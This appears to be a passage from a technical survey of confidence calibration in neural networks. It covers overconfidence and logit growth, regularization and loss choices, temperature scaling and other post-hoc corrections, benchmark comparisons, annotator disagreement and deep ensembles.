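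Guo and colleagues also trained a 6-layer convolutional network with and without batch normalization, a technique that stabilizes training by rescaling the values inside the network. Batch normalization made the network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, regardless of the learning rate (the size of the training steps). They could not pinpoint why.

Weight decay has a clearer connection to the logits. It adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, so the weights stop growing when the further drop in log loss would be smaller than the added penalty. Suppose that in the two-class example a single weight sets the gap m, and that the penalty is λm²/2. With λ = 0.01, training stops at a gap of 3.4 and a confidence of 0.97. With λ = 0.001, it stops at 5.2 and 0.995. Stopping at the calibrated confidence of 0.90 would take a λ of about 0.045, but nobody could determine this from the training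 images, because the network classifies all of them correctly.

Guo and colleagues found that increasing weight decay in a 110-layer ResNet kept improving calibration well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. A developer who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone will therefore tend to use too little for good calibration. The best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth of the weight decay of earlier ones.

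Accuracy and calibration also conflicted within a single training run of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Test error and test log loss both dropped when the learning rate fell at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). For the rest of the run, test log loss got worse while test error improved from 29% to 27%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the later training traded good probabilities for better accuracy.

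"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (Guo et al., 2017) reports that greater capacity and weaker regularization (restraints such as weight decay) are closely related to miscalibration, but it explicitly does not claim that they cause it. Changing a network's depth changes many things besides the size of its logits.

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *LiST* by limiting the logits themselves. They trained networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 with different Lipschitz constants, which set an upper limit on how fast the logits can change as the input changes.

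| Lipschitz constant | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | −0.230 |
| 4 | 78.2% | −0.135 |
| 16 | 85.5% | −0.032 |
| 32 | 86.7% | +0.015 |
| 128 | 88.6% | +0.055 |

Loosening this one limit changed the networks from strongly underconfident to overconfident. They passed the calibrated point somewhere between 16 and 32, and accuracy kept rising after that, so the most accurate network in the table is also the most overconfident. Weight decay showed the same pattern. This supports the explanation based on logit growth, at least for these networks and this dataset.

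### Overconfidence without memorization

A classifier can be overconfident even if it is far too small to memorize its training data. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves this for logistic regression, the two-class linear classifier trained on log loss. The classifier is overconfident even under ideal conditions, where some weight vector w* gives the true probabilities, there are many more examples (n) than weights (d), and the fitted weights ŵ stay finite. The overconfidence occurs at every predicted probability p between 0.5 and 1 and is roughly proportional to d/n.

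The cause is error in the estimated weights. With limited data, ŵ points in a slightly wrong direction, at some angle θ to w*. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, then among those with a fitted logit of s, the true logits have

mean = (length of w* / length of ŵ) × cos θ × s

standard deviation = length of w* × sin θ.

The mean and the spread of the true logit both make the true probability lower than the predicted one. Estimation error lengthens the estimated weight vector ŵ, so the mean true logit is smaller than the predicted logit s. The spread lowers the probability further because the logistic curve flattens as it approaches 1, so inputs with a true logit below the mean lose more probability than those above it gain.

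For example, suppose w* has length 2, the error in ŵ is perpendicular to w*, and cos²θ is 0.9. A prediction of 0.90 corresponds to a fitted logit of 2.2. The true logits of inputs with this prediction average 1.98, with a standard deviation of 0.63, so the event happens in only about 86% of these cases.

The proof assumes that there is no weight decay and that n and d grow in a fixed ratio. If d stays fixed while n grows, classical theory predicts overconfidence and underconfidence about equally often. The curve's shape also matters, since Bai and colleagues constructed a different S-shaped curve for which the classifier is underconfident over some range. Their main result covers classifiers with fewer weights than examples, so it doesn't measure how much of a deep network's overconfidence comes from this source, but it does rule out memorization as the only cause.

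### When minimizing log loss is enough

Some networks are well calibrated without any correction, and a theory of overconfidence has to account for them. The usual explanation is that a proper scoring rule such as log loss is lowest at the true probabilities, but real networks never reach those probabilities. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) require only that no gradual adjustment of the scores would lower the loss by much. An adjustment is gradual if the new score never changes abruptly as the original score changes. They prove that a network meeting this condition is close to calibrated, by a measure related to smooth ECE, and that any nearly calibrated network nearly meets the condition.

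They consider it plausible that well-trained deep networks meet this condition. For confidence to match accuracy on new inputs, though, the condition has to hold for the loss on new inputs. The two-class network with a logit gap of 4.4 fails that test, because halving its logits would lower the test loss from 0.452 to 0.325, even though it would raise the loss on the training images. The claim is therefore consistent with the results of Guo and colleagues, whose networks' training loss kept falling after the test loss had started to rise.

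*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025), by Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, concerns what to do about that turning point. Early stopping usually keeps the version of the network with the lowest log loss on held-out data. But log loss combines calibration error and refinement error, which can be lowest at different times in training.

Suppose further training takes the two-class network from 90% to 92% test accuracy while its logit gap grows from 2.2 to 4.4. Its test loss rises from 0.325 to 0.364, so the usual rule of choosing the version with the lowest loss would keep the earlier one. But if a correction then lowers the later version's confidence to 0.92, its loss falls to 0.279.

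*Rethinking Early Stopping* therefore recommends stopping when the refinement error is lowest, even if the model is overconfident at that point, and removing the calibration error afterwards. For logistic regression with many features, it proves that the two errors are lowest at different strengths of regularization, much as Guo and colleagues had observed with weight decay.

### Calibration and the curvature of the loss

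Other work connects calibration to sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves upward when the weights change slightly. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tracked both while training a small network on CIFAR-10 with five optimizers (rules for updating the weights). On the training images, ECE and sharpness rose and fell together, with average correlations between 0.63 and 0.92, depending on the optimizer.

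Training ECE and sharpness both depend on the margin, which is the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit. Let Q be the average of exp(−margin). Morosini and colleagues prove that once a network with K classes classifies every training example correctly, its training ECE lies between Q/K and (K − 1)Q. Sharpness is at most proportional to Q, as long as the logits are not too sensitive to changes in the weights. As the margins grow, Q shrinks, so both training ECE and sharpness have to fall.

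A low training ECE can be a bad sign. If the network classifies every training image correctly, the training ECE is one minus the average confidence, so it measures underconfidence. In the doubling example, the training ECE falls from 0.100 to 0.012 and then to 0.0002, while the test ECE rises from 0 to 0.100. Misclassified test images have negative margins, and nothing in training raises them.

The correlations on test images fit this account. They were 0.96 or higher for three optimizers, but only 0.15 for AdamW and −0.10 for Muon. Muon brought the training ECE close to zero but left the test ECE high. Low sharpness also doesn't seem to produce calibration by itself. SAM, an optimizer designed to find flat regions of the loss, kept sharpness lower than ordinary gradient descent, but its training ECE peaked at about the same level. Sharpness is therefore a doubtful guide to confidence on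 new inputs. The evidence so far comes only from small image tasks.

### Label smoothing, focal loss and mixup

If confidence grows because the training loss keeps falling, an obvious repair is to change the loss. Label smoothing changes the target. With two classes and a target of 0.95 for the true class, the loss on an example becomes

−0.95 log p − 0.05 log(1 − p),

where p is the probability of the true class. This is lowest at p = 0.95, or a logit gap of 2.9, and a larger gap raises the loss. The logits no longer have a reason to grow forever. But the developer has chosen the 0.95 in advance. It is too high for a network that will be right on 90% of new inputs and too low for one that will be right on 99%.

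Focal loss keeps the target at 1 but multiplies each example's log loss by (1 − p)^γ, so examples the network already gets confidently right count for very little. With γ = 2, a common choice, the loss shrinks like exp(−3m) instead of exp(−m) when the gap m is large. As with log loss, the gap still grows without limit on separable data, but only about a third as fast.

Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. If an event happens 90% of the time, the forecast with the lowest expected focal loss (for γ = 2) is about 0.69, so with unlimited data it would make a network badly underconfident. When focal loss improves calibration, this underconfidence roughly offsets the overconfidence caused by fitting the training set too closely, but the two effects are not guaranteed to match.

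Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, say 70% of a cat and 30% of a dog, and blends their labels in the same proportion. The loss on such an image is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, so raising the confidence further increases the loss. Minderer and colleagues list data augmentation, which includes mixup, among the strategies that researchers have proposed for better calibration.

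Chiron and colleagues compared label smoothing and focal loss with standard training on CIFAR-10, without any later recalibration.

| Training method | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard log loss | 93.0% | 0.047 | +0.047 |
| Label smoothing | 93.1% | 0.060 | −0.048 |
| Focal loss | 93.1% | 0.017 | +0.016 |

Label smoothing replaced overconfidence with an equal amount of underconfidence and had the highest ECE of the three. Focal loss removed about two thirds of the calibration error without reducing accuracy. The ranking could change with a different amount of smoothing or a different γ.

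Minderer and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks with different amounts of smoothing on artificially corrupted images. Before any correction, some smoothing always gave the lowest ECE, but the best amount depended on how severe the corruption was. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity.

They conclude that label smoothing shifts a network's confidence as a temperature does, but without fitting the size of the shift to data. They therefore advise training without it and recalibrating afterwards. Their result may be stronger evidence against smoothing than this explanation suggests. If smoothing only rescaled the logits, the fitted temperature would undo it and all the networks would perform equally well. The smoothed networks still did worse, so smoothing probably also changes the scores in ways that a single temperature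 cannot reverse.

### Learning accuracy and calibration together

Several methods from 2026 try to produce a network that needs no separate correction. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) keep the ordinary log loss and change only the learning rate. They treat the last layer, which computes the logits, as the part responsible for calibration, so they train it at a lower rate than the rest of the network. The method adds one setting but no parameters, and it needs no held-out data. They tested it on a 101-layer ResNet.

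| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 log loss | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.5% | 0.64 | 65.0% | 2.98 |
| Standard, then temperature scaling | 90.5% | 0.38 | 65.0% | 1.78 |
| Label smoothing | 90.1% | 0.43 | 65.8% | 1.58 |
| Slower last layer | 89.9% | 0.38 | 70.5% | 1.08 |
| Slower last layer and label smoothing | 89.9% | 0.38 | 72.7% | 1.31 |

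On CIFAR-10, the network with the slower last layer matched temperature scaling in log loss but was slightly less accurate. On CIFAR-100 its log loss was much lower, partly because it was more accurate, and temperature scaling cannot change accuracy. Some of the improvement may also come from fixing a poor training run, since the standard network's accuracy was 65%, well below the 72% that Guo and colleagues got from a ResNet of similar depth in 2017.

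CalMO, a method from Morosini and colleagues, adds two penalties to the log loss. One applies when a tiny, deliberately harmful change to an image alters the predicted probabilities, and the other when the margin changes steeply with the input. The penalties are meant to produce margins that also hold for images near the training examples. In a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, CalMO lowered the test ECE from 0.065 to 0.019 with Muon, from 0.081 to 0.056 with plain stochastic gradient descent and from 0.061 to 0.045 with AdamW, and accuracy rose in all three cases. With SAM, ECE fell only from 0.020 to 0.017. SAM with ordinary log loss was about as well calibrated as Muon with CalMO, and more accurate (85.0% versus 81.7%).

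Chiron and colleagues' method, LiST, adjusts the network's Lipschitz constant during training. After each epoch, it fits a temperature on held-out data and divides the constant by it. This lowers the constant if the network is overconfident, with a temperature above 1, and raises it if the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, the constant settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10. The resulting ECE was 0.008, the lowest in their comparison, which included label smoothing and focal loss.

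The network trained with LiST was 86.6% accurate, compared with 93.0% for standard training, so it made almost twice as many errors. However, LiST guarantees that small changes to an image cannot alter some of the network's answers, and rescaling the logits after training cannot provide that guarantee. The case for using LiST for calibration alone is weaker, because Chiron and colleagues did not recalibrate the standard network they compared it with. LiST also needs held-out data to fit its temperatures, though those examples can go back into the training set once the constant has settled.

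## Temperature scaling and other corrections fitted on held-out data

Temperature scaling corrects a trained network's confidence scores with a single number, the temperature T. Guo and colleagues proposed it in 2017, and it is probably still the most widely used recalibration method.

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on held-out examples and store the logits and the true labels.
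3. Find the T for which dividing all these logits by T gives the lowest log loss.
4. Divide the logits of every later input by the same T before applying softmax.

For example, a network might output logits of 5, 2 and 0 for three classes.

| T | Probabilities of the three classes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.998, 0.002, 0.000 |
| 1 (no correction) | 0.95, 0.05, 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.77, 0.17, 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.43, 0.32, 0.26 |

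A temperature T above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it, so the method can correct both overconfident and underconfident networks. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. With three or more classes, however, T can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence.

Fitting T is fast. Log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so a simple search cannot get stuck at the wrong value, and Guo and colleagues found T in about ten steps, which took a fraction of a second. The method assumes that later inputs resemble the held-out examples. This section covers only cases where they do, and even then one temperature cannot correct some errors.

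### The condition that the best temperature meets

Write α for 1/T. For an example with logits z₁, z₂, … and true class y, the log loss after scaling is

log(exp(αz₁) + exp(αz₂) + …) − αz_y.

Its derivative with respect to α is

(p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + …) − z_y,

where p₁, p₂, … are the scaled probabilities. The part in brackets is the expected logit, the average of the logits weighted by these probabilities. The log loss over all held-out examples is lowest where the derivatives sum to zero, which gives the condition that Guo and colleagues state: the average logit of the true class equals the average expected logit.

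Suppose the network outputs logits of 5, 2 and 0 for each of 100 held-out pictures, and the first class is correct for 80 pictures, the second for 15 and the third for 5. The average true-class logit is 0.80 × 5 + 0.15 × 2 = 4.3. The expected logit is 4.83 at T = 1 and 4.17 at T = 2. The two values are equal at T = 1.8, where the confidence is 0.80 and matches the accuracy.

This works perfectly because all 100 pictures have the same logits. In general, a single temperature can satisfy only one equation, but calibration requires accuracy to match confidence at every confidence level. With two classes and a gap of m between their logits, the equation requires m × (accuracy − confidence) to average zero. Overconfidence in one group can therefore cancel underconfidence in another, as in this invented example with two groups of equal size, where the best temperature is 2.

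| Logit gap | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 | Accuracy | Gap × (accuracy − confidence) at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.800 | +0.14 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.846 | −0.14 |

Temperature scaling halves the ECE, from 0.108 to 0.052. But the network is now underconfident by 7 percentage points in the first group and overconfident by 3.5 in the second, even though this temperature minimizes the log loss. The overall average confidence, 0.806, is also slightly below the overall accuracy, 0.823.

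How well temperature scaling works therefore depends on the kind of error the network makes. If all the logits are too large by the same factor, a single temperature corrects them completely. Logits grow during training, which produces roughly this kind of error, and Guo and colleagues found that the best T rose as training went on. After they applied temperature scaling to a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, all the bins of its reliability diagram were close to the diagonal.

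### Other correction functions

Temperature scaling is a simplified form of Platt scaling, which dates from 1999. The other methods in the table use more flexible functions, and most fail when there are too few held-out examples to fit those functions.

| Method | What it fits | Numbers to fit for K classes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One divisor for all logits | 1 | Leaves errors that differ between classes or confidence levels |
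| Platt scaling | A factor and an offset for the logit of a two-class network | 2 | The true curve may have another shape |
| Vector scaling | A factor and an offset for each class | 2K | Overfits when there are many classes |
| Matrix scaling | New logits that are weighted sums of all the old ones, plus offsets | K(K + 1) | Overfits much sooner |
| Dirichlet calibration | The same sums on log probabilities, with a penalty on large weights between classes and large offsets | K(K + 1) | Can still overfit despite the penalty |
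| Histogram binning | The observed frequency in each bin of scores | One per bin | Merges different scores and jumps at bin edges |
| Isotonic regression | A staircase that never goes down | One per step | Merges scores on the same step and follows noise in small samples |
| Spline calibration | A smooth curve, with a penalty on bending | Depends on the penalty | Needs a separate curve for each class, which works poorly with many classes |

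Platt scaling turns the logit z into the probability 1/(1 + exp(−(az + b))). With b = 0 it is temperature scaling for two classes, and the offset b can correct a network that favours one class. Berta and colleagues explain that the formula comes from assuming that each class's scores follow a normal distribution, with the same variance in both classes. If the variances differ, the right formula also contains a z² term, which quadratic scaling adds. Beta calibration also has three parameters, but it replaces the normal distributions with beta distributions, which suit scores between 0 and 1.

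Matrix scaling can correct confusions between particular classes. If a network often misclassifies trucks as cars, a high logit for "truck" can reduce the corrected logit for "car". But the method uses a weight for every pair of classes, so it must fit 110 numbers for 10 classes, 10,100 for 100 and just over a million for 1,000.

The binning methods don't assume a particular formula for the correction. Suppose that in three equally large groups of held-out answers, with confidence near 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the shares of right answers are 50%, 80% and 70%. Histogram binning outputs these shares, so an answer with an original confidence of 0.7 gets a higher corrected score than one with 0.8. Isotonic regression doesn't allow such reversals. It merges neighbouring groups that are in the wrong order, so both of the higher groups get 0.75. Merging removes some noise, but also any real difference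 between 0.7 and 0.8. Centred isotonic regression preserves the original order by joining the middles of the steps with straight lines.

Spline calibration fits a smooth curve directly. Its loss includes a penalty that grows with the curvature, so the curve bends only where the data clearly support it.

### Extending two-class methods to many classes

Histogram binning, isotonic regression and spline calibration correct one probability at a time. For a network with many classes, practitioners usually extend these methods with a one-versus-rest approach. They fit a separate function for each class, then divide the corrected probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one.

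*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) describes two problems with fitting a separate correction function for each class. Each function has very few positive examples, since a held-out set of 25,000 ImageNet pictures contains only about 25 of each class. The corrections can also change the predicted class. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, histogram binning raised the error rate of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 22.3% to 48.1%, while isotonic regression raised it only to 22.9%.

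The 2024 paper proposes replacing the separate problems for each class with the single problem of whether the network's answer is right. A two-class method then needs to fit only one function, from the confidence to the probability that the answer is right, and it uses every held-out example. The correction doesn't change the answer because it comes after the network has chosen it.

The same idea changes how temperature scaling treats wrong answers. Ordinary log loss falls as the probability of the true class rises, so minimizing it lowers the confidence in a wrong answer only indirectly. Under the new loss, a wrong answer with confidence s adds −log(1 − s) to the loss, so lowering s reduces the loss directly. The paper reports that ordinary temperature scaling usually leaves some overconfidence and that the new loss reduces it. But the method corrects only the top-class probability, so it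 cannot help a doctor who needs to know the probability of the second most likely disease.

Arad and Rosset (2025), in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, keep all the class probabilities. They argue that one-versus-rest isotonic regression performs badly because it fits each class's function without accounting for the later division that makes the probabilities sum to one. Their main method fits one rising function for all classes together and evaluates the loss after that division. They compared eight options, including no correction, on seven image or text datasets. By average rank in log loss, their method beat temperature scaling on six of the seven. On ImageNet, it ranked first for every network, while ordinary one-versus-rest isotonic regression always ranked last, behind no correction. The method's developers ran these tests themselves.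 Because the method uses one function for all classes, it cannot correct errors that differ between classes.

### The comparison of 2017

Guo and colleagues compared the methods on the 19 combinations of network and dataset they had used to measure overconfidence. The table gives the ECE for six of these combinations.

| Network and data | No correction | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram binning | Isotonic |
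|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 25.49% | 2.66% | 4.99% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.88% | 1.00% | 0.58% | 0.81% |
| ResNet-50, 200 bird species | 9.19% | 1.85% | 3.00% | 21.13% | 4.34% | 5.22% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% | 2.23% | no result | 4.36% | 4.77% |
| TreeLSTM, film reviews | 6.63% | 1.84% | 1.84% | 1.84% | 1.93% | 1.65% |
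| Averaging network, Reuters news | 0.85% | 0.91% | 0.66% | 1.58% | 1.75% | 1.15% |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, removed more than nine tenths of the ECE of the ResNet on CIFAR-100. Vector scaling, which fits 200 numbers for the same network, did no better. Its factors were nearly equal for all classes, so it was in effect the same correction as temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of these networks was essentially one-dimensional. Temperature scaling failed to help only on the Reuters articles, where the network was already well calibrated.

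Matrix scaling did worse on the same network than no correction, and it raised the error rate from 27.8% to 38.8%. It overfitted because it had to fit 10,100 parameters on only 5,000 held-out images. On ImageNet, the fit did not converge. Matrix scaling worked well on CIFAR-10, where it had only 110 parameters to fit on 5,000 images. For ResNet-110, its log loss on the CIFAR-10 test images was slightly lower than that of temperature scaling (0.205 versus 0.210). Guo and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a correction with tens of thousands of parameters will overfit a small held-out set, even with regularization.

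Comparing corrections by ECE alone misses much of the harm that they can do, and it makes histogram binning look better than it was. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, binning reduced the ECE by 84% but the log loss only from 1.50 to 1.44, whereas temperature scaling reduced the log loss to 1.04. On ImageNet, binning reduced the ECE of ResNet-152 but raised its log loss from 0.90 to 1.45.

### Post-Hoc Improvement and the CalArena benchmark

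Berta and colleagues' May 2026 benchmark, CalArena, measures both this harm and the benefit. Its main measure, Post-Hoc Improvement, is the average loss on test data before the correction minus the average loss after it. The loss can be any proper scoring rule, and CalArena uses the Brier score because one confident mistake can make log loss infinite. Unlike ECE, Post-Hoc Improvement penalizes a method for any refinement its correction destroys.

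For the 1,000 invented predictions with scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.55, replacing each score with the accuracy observed at that score gives a Post-Hoc Improvement of 0.005. Replacing every score with 0.80 gives −0.013, although both replacements bring the ECE to zero.

The benchmark covers nearly 2,000 experiments, each consisting of one model's predictions on one dataset. For each experiment, Berta and colleagues calculated the share of other methods that each method beat, then averaged these win rates across experiments. Win rates don't account for the size of a win, so they show which method is likely to be best but not whether the difference matters.

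| Tasks | Number of experiments | Highest-ranked methods |
|---|---|---|
| Tables of data, two classes | 1,146 | Quadratic scaling, beta calibration and spline calibration |
| Images, two classes | 13 | Platt scaling on logits |
| Tables of data, several classes | 604 | Structured matrix scaling; on the newer models, level with spline calibration and vector scaling |
| Images, several classes | 20 | Structured matrix scaling |
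| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 8 | Ensemble temperature scaling |

Smooth functions did better than binning in almost every case. On the older tabular models, histogram binning was worse than no correction for two-class tasks, as was one-versus-rest binning for multiclass tasks. Centred isotonic regression did better than ordinary isotonic regression, although the only difference is that it connects the same groups with sloping lines instead of steps. Binning methods still ranked well by ECE with 15 bins, as they had in 2017.

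Structured matrix scaling ranked first on average over the multiclass tasks other than ImageNet. Its win rate on images was about 0.95, and every correction had a win rate of at least 0.2 on images. Plain matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration, which have as many parameters, hardly improved on temperature scaling. Spline calibration ranked fourth. It was most competitive on datasets with three classes, but lost to structured matrix scaling more often as datasets with more classes were added to the comparison.

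Berta and his three co-authors also developed structured matrix scaling, so its first place needs independent confirmation. They ran every method with fixed settings, and tuning might help some competitors. Only 41 of the experiments concern images, and none concern language models. Many of the tabular experiments use decision trees and other models that are not neural networks. The ranking is based on the full list of probabilities and could differ for the top-class confidence alone.

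On ImageNet, Berta and colleagues found that vector scaling never improved on the uncorrected network when they applied it to raw logits, but it did help when they applied it to the logarithms of the probabilities. Adding the same constant to all of an example's logits does not change the softmax probabilities, but it does change the result of vector scaling, which multiplies each logit by a different factor. Using the logarithms of the probabilities removes any such constant.

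### Why regularization changes the verdict on flexible methods

A correction can fail because its formula is too simple to correct the network's errors, or because its parameters can't be estimated precisely enough from the held-out data. Temperature scaling has only the first problem, while plain matrix scaling mostly has the second.

If the best value for a weight connecting two classes in matrix scaling is 0.1, and the held-out data can determine it only with a standard error of 0.3, fitting it freely gives an expected squared error of 0.09. Leaving it at zero, as temperature scaling does, gives an error of only 0.01. The best compromise is to shrink the estimate to a tenth of its size, which gives an error of 0.009. With 100 times as much data, the standard error falls to 0.03. Free fitting then gives an error of 0.0009, while leaving the weight at zero still gives 0.01, so the best compromise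 is to shrink the estimate only to about nine tenths of its size.

With 100 classes there are 9,900 such weights, and their errors add up. A penalty on large weights shrinks them all, but how much they should shrink depends on the amount of data. With 5,000 examples, a penalty that works well for 10 classes can be far too weak for 100.

Structured matrix scaling applies separate penalties to the factors that multiply a class's own logit, the weights between classes and the offsets, and sets their strength from the number of classes and held-out examples. If the data are scarce, the weights between classes stay near zero and the method behaves much like a simpler one. It can use its extra flexibility when there are enough data. Similarly, Berta and colleagues found that a general-purpose tree method overfitted as a correction until they restricted it to shallow trees and functions that never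 decrease.

Unregularized matrix scaling does overfit, as the 2017 measurements showed, but the broader claim that regularization cannot fix such methods no longer holds. The image tasks in CalArena include CIFAR-100 and the dataset of 200 bird species, two of the datasets on which matrix scaling failed in 2017.

The old advice to use simple methods such as temperature scaling has so far held for 1,000 classes. Structured matrix scaling would have about a million parameters with that many classes, and Berta and colleagues considered it too slow to run. The best method on ImageNet was ensemble temperature scaling, a weighted average of the temperature-scaled probabilities, the original probabilities and equal probabilities for all classes. Ordinary temperature scaling was also among the few methods that helped.

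### Errors that differ by class or by input

Suppose a network gives a confidence of 0.90 to every picture, and is correct on 97% of the pictures it calls vehicles and 83% of those it calls animals. If both answers are equally common, its overall accuracy is 90%, so the top-class ECE is zero and a function of the confidence alone has nothing to correct. But the confidence is too low for vehicles and too high for animals. Vector scaling can correct both errors because it has separate parameters for each class. It ranks above temperature scaling on the image tasks in CalArena, which suggests that real networks have errors of this kind.

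Errors can also differ between inputs of the same class, such as sharp and blurred pictures of cats. Adaptive temperature scaling tries to correct these by computing a separate temperature for each input. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, tested a version that calculates the temperature from four properties of the logits: the largest logit, its gap to the second largest, the confidence and how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. This version had a slightly higher ECE than a single temperature in all eight combinations of dataset and network they tested. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the ECE was 4.40% with the adaptive version and 4.29% with a single temperature.

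This is weak evidence against adaptive temperatures in general. Tao and colleagues ran the method as a baseline for their own, and they fitted it to majority labels but scored it against the votes of many annotators. In five of the eight cases, its log loss against those votes was slightly lower than a single temperature's. The four properties also come from the logits alone, so they can identify a blurred picture only if the blur affects the logits.

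### Labels on which people disagree

All these corrections treat the held-out labels as correct. But many datasets record only the majority vote of several annotators, who sometimes disagree. If 70% of annotators see a cat in a blurred picture and 30% see a dog, the recorded label is "cat". Log loss on this label keeps falling as the predicted probability of "cat" approaches 1, whereas log loss averaged over the votes is lowest at 0.70. A temperature fitted to majority labels therefore tends to be too low to match the votes.

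Tao and colleagues demonstrate this on artificial data with three clusters of points, where only the middle cluster is ambiguous. Fitting the temperature to majority labels gave T = 0.62, which raised the confidence. The ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% against labels drawn at random from the true probabilities.

They then ran tests on four datasets, using two networks for each. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. From ChaosNLI they used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with 100 judgments of whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST, contain pictures of skin lesions. The table gives the ECE against labels drawn at random from the votes, for one network per dataset.

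| Data and network | No correction | T from majority labels | T from all votes | T from one random vote per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.51% | 1.45% |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.79% | 10.55% | 3.22% | 2.82% |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | 25.87% | 18.72% | 9.76% | 10.09% |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | 34.56% | 22.25% | 5.13% | 5.07% |

On these datasets, fitting the temperature to majority labels helped, but it left much more error than fitting it to the votes. For the ResNet-50, the temperature rose from 2.03 to 3.18. With majority labels, the more flexible Dirichlet calibration did worse than temperature scaling in seven of the eight cases, so the added flexibility did not make up for the poorer labels.

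The last column matters most in practice because it shows that one random vote per example was about as good as the full set of votes. This is because the log loss on a random vote equals, on average, the log loss on all the votes. A developer can therefore have each held-out example labelled once, by a randomly chosen annotator, for the price of ordinary labelling, but it would be a mistake to take a majority vote before fitting the correction.

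The results for skin lesions are less certain. Tao and colleagues had no individual readings by dermatologists, so they simulated them from a table of how often doctors confuse one condition with another. In this simulation an obvious melanoma produces as much disagreement as a doubtful one. The sizes of the errors in the last two rows therefore depend partly on the simulation.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026), a smaller, single-author preprint, studied the same question. It tested three ResNets on CIFAR-10H and three BERT-family language models on two parts of ChaosNLI, using three random seeds for each of the nine combinations. It compared temperatures fitted to majority labels with temperatures fitted to the annotators' votes, using the Brier score against those votes. The majority-label temperatures gave worse scores in all nine combinations, by 0.002 to 0.003 for images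 and 0.045 to 0.134 for language. Isotonic regression gave similar differences.

Dogah's results point in the same direction as those of Tao and colleagues, but the size of the language effect is doubtful. Dogah fitted the first temperature by log loss on one set of examples and the second by Brier score on another, so the labels were not the only difference. Tao and colleagues used the same examples and loss for both temperatures, and their Brier scores on ChaosNLI differed by only 0.017 and 0.020, although their networks also differed from Dogah's. For images, where both studies used the same kind of pictures, their results are nearly the same.

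Dogah also reports that the difference grows with model size, but the evidence is thin. For images it grows from 0.002 to 0.003, and on one part of ChaosNLI the order is reversed. On the other part, the largest model was right only 53% of the time, compared with 75% and 71% for the smaller ones, so its larger difference may reflect poor training.

Whether votes are the right target depends on what the confidence is supposed to predict. If the task is to predict how people will judge a sentence, their disagreement is part of what the classifier should predict. But a skin lesion is either malignant or not, and the share of dermatologists who say "melanoma" when shown a picture may differ from the share of such lesions that turn out to be malignant. A hospital that wants the probability of cancer would do better to recalibrate on held-out biopsy labels than on the votes or the majority label.

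## Averaging several trained networks

Recalibration corrects the scores of one trained network and usually leaves its answers alone, whereas averaging the outputs of several networks changes both the scores and the answers. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed this averaging method, called a deep ensemble, as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which work with a probability distribution over the weights.

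1. Choose one network design and a proper scoring rule, such as log loss, as the training loss.
2. Train M copies on the full training set, each from different random weights and with the examples in a different random order.
3. Run all M copies on each new input and average their probabilities, class by class.

The recommended number of networks, M, is 5. Older ensemble methods often use bagging, which trains each member on a random sample of the data so that the members differ. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse. A sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the networks' random starting weights already made them different enough.

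### How disagreement lowers confidence

Suppose three networks classify a picture as "cat" or "dog".

| Probability of "cat" from each network | Ensemble's probability of "cat" | Average of the members' own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.95, 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.99, 0.95, 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In the first row, one network's low confidence brings the ensemble's confidence well below that of the other two networks. In the second row, the third network predicts "dog" with a confidence of 0.90. The ensemble's confidence is only 0.68, even though each network has a confidence of at least 0.90 in its own prediction.

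In the last row the members agree, so the confidence stays high. If the picture shows a dog, the ensemble makes the same mistake as its members, with the same high confidence. Averaging can only reduce errors that differ between members, so it doesn't correct an error they all share, such as one they learned from the same wrong labels.
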